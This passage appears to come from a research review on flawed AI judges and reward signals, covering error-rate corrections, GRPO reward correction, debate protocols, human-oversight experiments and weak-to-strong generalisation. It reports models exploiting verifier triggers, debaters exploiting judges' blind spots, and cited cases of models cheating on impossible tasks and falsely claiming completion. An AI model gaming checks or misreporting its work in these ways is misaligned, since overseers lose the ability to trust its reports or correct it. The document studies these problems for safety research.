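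Suppose a model answers well on 80% of ordinary questions and 20% of unwelcome ones, which comes to 74% overall. The judge accepts 73.4% of its answers, which happens to be nearly right. Correcting with the combined rates raises this estimate to 85%. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring and correcting each class separately and averaging the results. Here that recovers the true 74%, because the formula still works when J is negative.

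### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

A developer with 200 trusted labels could ignore the judge and estimate the share of good answers from the labels alone. If half the answers are good, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way, compared with 49 points for the corrected judge with a J of 0.14.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited AI verdicts. If half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right on more than about 85% of each, which means a J above 0.71. At 90% accuracy, the corrected judge is more precise if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. Closer to 0% or 100%, human labels alone are already precise.

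The study tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. The Chatbot Arena result may understate the judges' ability, because the study treated every vote as correct and so counted legitimate differences in taste as judge errors.

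The choice is not all or nothing. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers, starts with the share of good answers in the human labels and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Ȳ is the share of labelled answers that people marked as good, and the bracket is how much more often the judge accepts test answers than labelled ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge. If half the answers are good and the judge is 90% accurate on good and bad answers alike, the estimate with the best λ is as precise as one from nearly three times as many human labels. The simple correction is only as precise as an estimate from less than twice as many. With a J of 0.14, the best λ is close to zero and the judge adds almost no precision.

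PPI++ works only if the labelled answers resemble the test answers. Suppose half the labelled answers and 80% of the test answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It then accepts 60% of the labelled answers and 78% of the test answers, so with λ = 1 the PPI++ estimate is 0.50 + (0.78 − 0.60), or 68%. The simple correction gives the right figure, 80%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the labelled answers. A developer can therefore reuse those rates to evaluate several models, provided the judge has the same error rates on each model's answers.

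### Correcting the reward during training

A developer can apply the same algebra to each reward in reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues call this backward correction. It replaces a reward *r* of 0 or 1 with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

If the verifier accepts 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Good answers then receive 1 on average and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

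GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or positive rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. In Dr. GRPO, the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by J. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty but does not change which answers in a group the reward favours.

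Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. An accepted answer gets a weight equal to that rate, and a rejected answer gets the rate minus 1. For the same verifier, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average zero for good answers and −0.7 for bad ones, so training works by making bad answers less likely. This version was less sensitive to wrong estimates of the error rates because it doesn't divide by J.

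The forward weight is the raw reward minus the true-positive rate. Subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged before GRPO's normalisation, so under the same assumptions the average update from uncorrected rewards is already in the right direction. Any advantage of the forward weights must come from how the updates behave in practice. For example, a group of answers that the verifier rejects entirely normally gives GRPO no learning signal, but with a true-positive rate of 0.8, each of those answers gets a forward weight of −0.8.

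Cai and colleagues estimate a rule-based checker's false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the answers it rejects to a small AI judge. Suppose the checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and the judge overturns 2 of the 10 rejections it sees. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected 8 of the 68 good answers, a false-negative rate of about 12%.

They trained four models on maths problems. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

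| Model | Before training | Checker | AI judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the checker's result. Without the correction, rewarding answers that won their appeal did worse than the checker alone for three of the four models. The small judge's false acceptances may be the reason, since they entered the reward uncorrected.

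In another test, the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The forward correction raised the average score from 17.6 to 31.9. But J was positive for every format, so the test did not cover inverted judgements.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on 1,494 labelled examples and then corrected the rewards in Dr. GRPO. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school maths problems and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming. In some of their tests with artificial errors, a model trained on corrected rewards beat one trained on perfect rewards, in one case scoring 71.0% against 65.7%. Undoing the errors alone cannot explain that, and the researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps a model generalise.

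These corrections fail when the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave half the training problems wrong answer keys, taken from the model's own mistakes, and applied forward correction with the true error rates. Forward correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and every method they tried stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. With real human errors in database queries, models trained with this correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on data with the errors fixed.

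A wrong answer key makes J negative for its question whenever the model gives the matching wrong answer. The gradient corrections, like the corrected preference loss, use average error rates, so they cannot reverse the reward only where it is backwards. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either correction against exploitable errors.

### Error rates that change with the model

A judge's error rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong model, the AI judge caught 68% of the weak model's wrong answers (its true-negative rate) but only 17% of the strong model's, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

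Suppose the judge accepted 90% of good answers from both models. Its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. If half the strong model's answers were good, the judge would accept about 87% of all that model's answers, and a correction based on the old rates would put the share of good answers at 94%.

Gupta and Joshi found that wrongful rejections affected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A judge that accepted 51% of good answers and 83% of bad ones on the same problems would have a J of −0.32. These two acceptance rates come from separate breakdowns, so they do not show that this happened, but they suggest that hard problems are a sensible place to look for inversion.

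The comparison used different models rather than following one model through training, so it does not show how quickly a judge's error rates change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring these rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Anyone using the rates to correct rewards would need to update them more often. The appeals method provides updates for wrongful rejections, but it treats every answer the checker accepts as correct, so it would miss a rise in false acceptances.

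### Where to spend trusted labels during training

A trusted verifier can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifier with a perfect one. Gupta and Joshi report that with the perfect verifier every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but it had to be used every 2 steps to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models kept producing the trigger.

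The earlier experiments suggest why. Once every answer contains "Certainly", the model learns only from the trusted steps, so learning continues slowly. A wrong answer containing "python" earns a reward on nine steps in ten if the perfect verifier covers only the tenth, but on only half the steps if it covers every other one. In the earlier experiments, the models also didn't use this trick when the flawed verifier accepted it only half the time. But a developer who can get trusted rewards on half of all steps has much less reason to use the flawed verifier.

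Trusted labels are more useful when they target likely errors. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained models on their own majority answers and obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented collapse when the labels went to likely errors, but not when they went to randomly chosen problems.

Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 250 of 1,000 problems. Placing 200 trusted labels at random would correct about 50 of these errors and leave 200, while perfect targeting would correct 200 and leave 50. Real targeting will fall between the two, but errors are often concentrated enough for it to help. In Zhang's study of weak unit tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances that an audit had predicted.

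Disagreement between raters is an obvious guide to where trusted labels are needed, but some labels also have to go to items on which all the raters agree. Raters who share a blind spot agree on the items it causes them to get wrong, so a developer who labels only disputed items will never check these.

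## Training designs for judges who are wrong in unknown places

Some tasks are so hard that nobody can supply trusted labels. Even experts may be unable to agree, for instance, whether a long statistical analysis written by an AI system is sound. For such tasks, a developer can change how judges reach their verdicts so that a limited number of mistakes no longer decides the outcome, or can train on the flawed ratings and hope the model learns the intended task anyway.

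### Debate in brief

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge work they could not check alone. Two AI models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person decides which one wins. Each debater can attack one part of the other's argument, then one part of the reply, until the dispute narrows to a question simple enough for the judge to answer. The winner earns the reward, so training should favour the truth if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

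That assumption can fail when a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in a reasonable time. Barnes described these obfuscated arguments in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem with a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates the probability that each is true. A person judges only the last round.

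These protocols treat the judge's final answers as correct. If people are regularly wrong about some class of simple questions, a debater can learn to exploit those errors by steering every dispute towards that class.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes a debate that tolerates such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. If H(x) is the human answer to question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

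$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a rule R that marks some questions for rejection, subject to the same limit:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any other. Alice therefore wins only if her argument still succeeds under every set of changes that the limit allows. If the assumption holds and Bob knows which questions people answer incorrectly, he can mark those questions and correct the answers without having to convince anyone that they were wrong. A false claim then cannot win because of human error.

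The drawback is that Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so some true claims lose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. To overturn the claim, Bob has to overwrite 17 answers if 66 papers support it, but only one if 50 do. If he can change at most five, Alice wins when 66 papers support her claim and loses when 50 do, although the claim is true in both cases.

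Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, which makes it far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate, then restoring it to that state before asking it whether to reject each question. The developer can check that the copy stays within the limit on rejections by trying it on questions drawn from μ and counting how many it rejects, which requires no trusted labels. But the copy has to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving does not know how to avoid that. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds for debaters with limited computing power.

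### Which questions the fraction refers to

The size of ε means little until someone specifies μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily face from those that trained debaters lead them to, and the two may be very different.

Suppose people always get questions about one subtle kind of statistical reasoning wrong and get everything else right. Such questions make up 1% of ordinary questions, so people start out 99% accurate. Dishonest debaters learn to exploit this, and after training, 950 of every 1,000 debates end on a question of this kind, so people's accuracy on the questions they see falls to 5%.

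| Bob's limit of 1% applies to | Final questions he can overwrite, out of 1,000 | Human errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | all 950 of the statistical ones | 0 |
| Questions that end debates | 10 | 940 |

With the second choice, the assumption behind the protocol is false, because people are wrong on 95% of the relevant questions. The first choice looks better, but it gives Bob a lot of power. He could use the same 1% to overwrite every answer about some other narrow subject on which people are reliable, and then no true claim about it could win.

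Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post, using the example of whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. Bob could overwrite every answer that bears on that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Irving's reply did not address this. Setting the limit separately for each subject would stop Bob from overwriting every answer in a subject, but the developer would then have to assume that people are wrong on at most 1% of questions in every subject, which is false under local inversion.

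### Can anyone verify the fraction?

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer to compare with theirs.

Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can in some cases give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with ordinary judgements gives some idea of the error rate, provided the developer knows μ. The comparison would detect errors caused by haste or ignorance, but not a bias that the larger team shares.

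Irving's second suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it slightly. He concedes that this isn't a great option. It gives the most protection that still lets the system make progress, which may be less than the protection needed. If people are wrong on 5% of questions but the system can make useful arguments only with ε up to 2%, the developer would set ε just under 2%, and the system would work well but still be unsafe.

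Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single fraction describes human error too crudely. Tired raters make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated raters make mistakes in a predictable direction, so a model of human error should include its causes. Bob could use such a model to decide where to look, but it would need its own evidence, which would be difficult to get for the hardest questions.

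### Rejecting arguments that depend on one answer

Two studies from 2026 examine whether a conclusion would still hold if some answers within the argument itself were wrong, so there is no need to choose a wider set of questions.

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can either pick one to dispute or show that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must be false, so Bob has about a 26% chance of exposing her with one random pick and about a 95% chance with ten independent picks. If she says that 50 papers support it, only one of them has to be false and Bob might have to check them all, so the protocol forbids arguments this close. Li and colleagues prove that honest play is the best strategy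 for both debaters, whatever the other does.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a related requirement can remove the need for an opponent. If the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, a single AI can prove its result to a checker who tests only a few of those answers. This is useful because debate needs two AIs of similar ability, at least one of them truthful.

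Both results mainly protect against an AI that misreports what the judge would say. They also limit the harm from a few mistaken judgements, but not from a judge who is wrong about most of the answers in one argument. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. This helps with scattered mistakes, but voting can make things worse when most raters share the same mistake, as with the earlier panel of nine raters.

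### What happened when people checked an AI's answers

Theories of debate contain little about how real judges behave. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find an AI's mistakes when they had already seen its answer and knew it was usually right.

In the study, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check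 its answer.

The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, and neither group did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly worse, but this difference did not appear among the other 39. One likely reason the lists did not help is that they were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

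Online research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can reasonably become more confident after one search that finds nothing, but their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, because the contradictions they do find should outweigh the fruitless searches. The increase therefore suggests a real bias, though it is based on only 12 wrong answers. The experiment also had no group that researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from seeing it.

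These judgements were probably a weak training signal rather than a reversed one. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy does not show how much, because a person who accepts every answer scores 75% with a J of zero, while one who accepts 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones scores 74% with a J of 0.26.

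In an earlier experiment with 192 participants, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew the answers to and otherwise trusted the model.

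That strategy can produce a high score without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%, while the model gets 70% right both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person defers whenever unsure, the pair scores 82%. The pair loses its advantage over the model alone if the model also knows everything the person knows. The transcripts are only suggestive, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations under almost any strategy. On QuALITY, a test about long stories that participants had no time to read, message counts did not predict accuracy.

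Other studies have found that judges do better with debate than with advice from a single AI, but the adviser in those studies argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a protocol beat those who received a leading model's best answer. They tested simple protocols and an old model, so their results do not rule out that full debates could succeed.

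Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, give two possible reasons why judges of debates might become less accurate on harder questions. Judges may find the debates harder to follow without favouring either side, which weakens the training signal. Or debaters may find that false arguments win more often, which can reverse the signal so that training rewards lying. To help tell these cases apart, the researchers published worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Others can use these to check whether the winning debater pointed to a real error.

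### Learning the right task from flawed labels

The alternative to improving the judgements is to rely on generalisation, since a capable model trained on flawed labels might still learn what the labels were meant to teach. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this with a small language model in place of the human. The researchers trained the small model on a task, used its answers as labels to train a larger model, and compared that model with one trained on correct labels. Suppose the small model scores 60%, the larger model scores 72% after training on its answers, and training on correct labels would have given 80%. The larger model has then recovered 12 of the 20 missing points, or 60% of the gap.

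Student models often did better than their supervisors. They can do this because they start with knowledge their supervisors lack. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student that scores 60% could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that scores 70%. On this account, a student with the same blind spots as its supervisor has less to gain.

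In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the kind of error also made a large difference to what the student learned. The experiment compared random label errors, errors the student could imitate perfectly because the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, and a mix of the two. Students copied many more of the errors that were easy to predict.

The same difference appeared earlier with reward models. If 80% of the labels are correct, a student with enough data could approach 100% accuracy when the errors are random, but would stay at 80% if it learned the supervisor's pattern of errors.

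In the main experiments, where the errors came from real small models, the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. This may not carry over to human supervisors. A small model's mistakes come partly from its limited capacity and may not follow a pattern that a larger model can easily learn. People's mistakes are often more regular, and, as noted earlier, pre-training may make them easier to learn.

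Later work mostly supports this caution. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* identifies conditions on the structure of the data and the rules the student can learn under which the student corrects its supervisor's errors. One proposed safeguard is to train only briefly on the flawed labels, so the student has less time to learn their errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a mathematical model with biased labels, brief training does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data.

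*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors and data that share a misleading association, such as one between the correct label and a demographic group. It finds that the student can fail to improve on its supervisor and proposes a remedy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the data changed. Their method learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while training the student. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on the changed data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. But it cannot do much if all the supervisors make the same mistake.

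*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on those labels. If the predictor learns from questions with known answers, how well it works on harder questions depends on whether mistakes there show the same signs in the activations. Developers have no such activations to read for human raters.

### Undetected errors in AI-written safety research

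These problems become more serious if AI systems do the research on whether their successors are safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is regularly wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

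Part of the argument is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI's reports contain 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 200 | 110 |
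| Errors reviewers catch | 100 | 19 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 100 | 91 |

Reviewers would see an improvement of 81%, while the number of errors they missed would fall by only 9%. The research in this example would improve, but confidence in it would grow much faster. If subtle errors made reports more persuasive, training could also make those errors more common.

Agreement among papers is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in 10 million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all mislead when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. AI-written papers may be especially prone to this because the systems that write them share training data and methods, much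 as a panel of AI judges counts as only a few independent votes. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs is not enough.

Human research has the same weaknesses, but other fields can usually correct mistakes by trying things out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI may not be able to do this, because a wrong assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. Debate may not solve the problem. It breaks a question into parts that still need judgement, and it has no good way to recombine uncertain, correlated answers. Debate could still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

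The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so they are evidence that current models make serious mistakes under pressure, but they don't measure how many mistakes go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

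Measuring the effect requires tasks where someone knows the truth but the reviewers do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or finished research projects whose results were published after the AI's training cutoff. A direct test would train a model on non-experts' approval and have experts mark every error in its output before and after training. If the non-experts caught a similar share of errors both times, that would count against the claim that training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Repeating the test with harder tasks would show whether the share they catch falls as the gap between reviewer and model widens.

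Bowkis and colleagues propose a different test for the argument about correlated evidence. They would ask AI systems to predict sets of related events, which would show whether the systems overcount evidence from a shared source. They also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. For debate, AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda calls for trials of the prover-estimator protocol with human participants and for experiments on how much small changes in the input alter the result.
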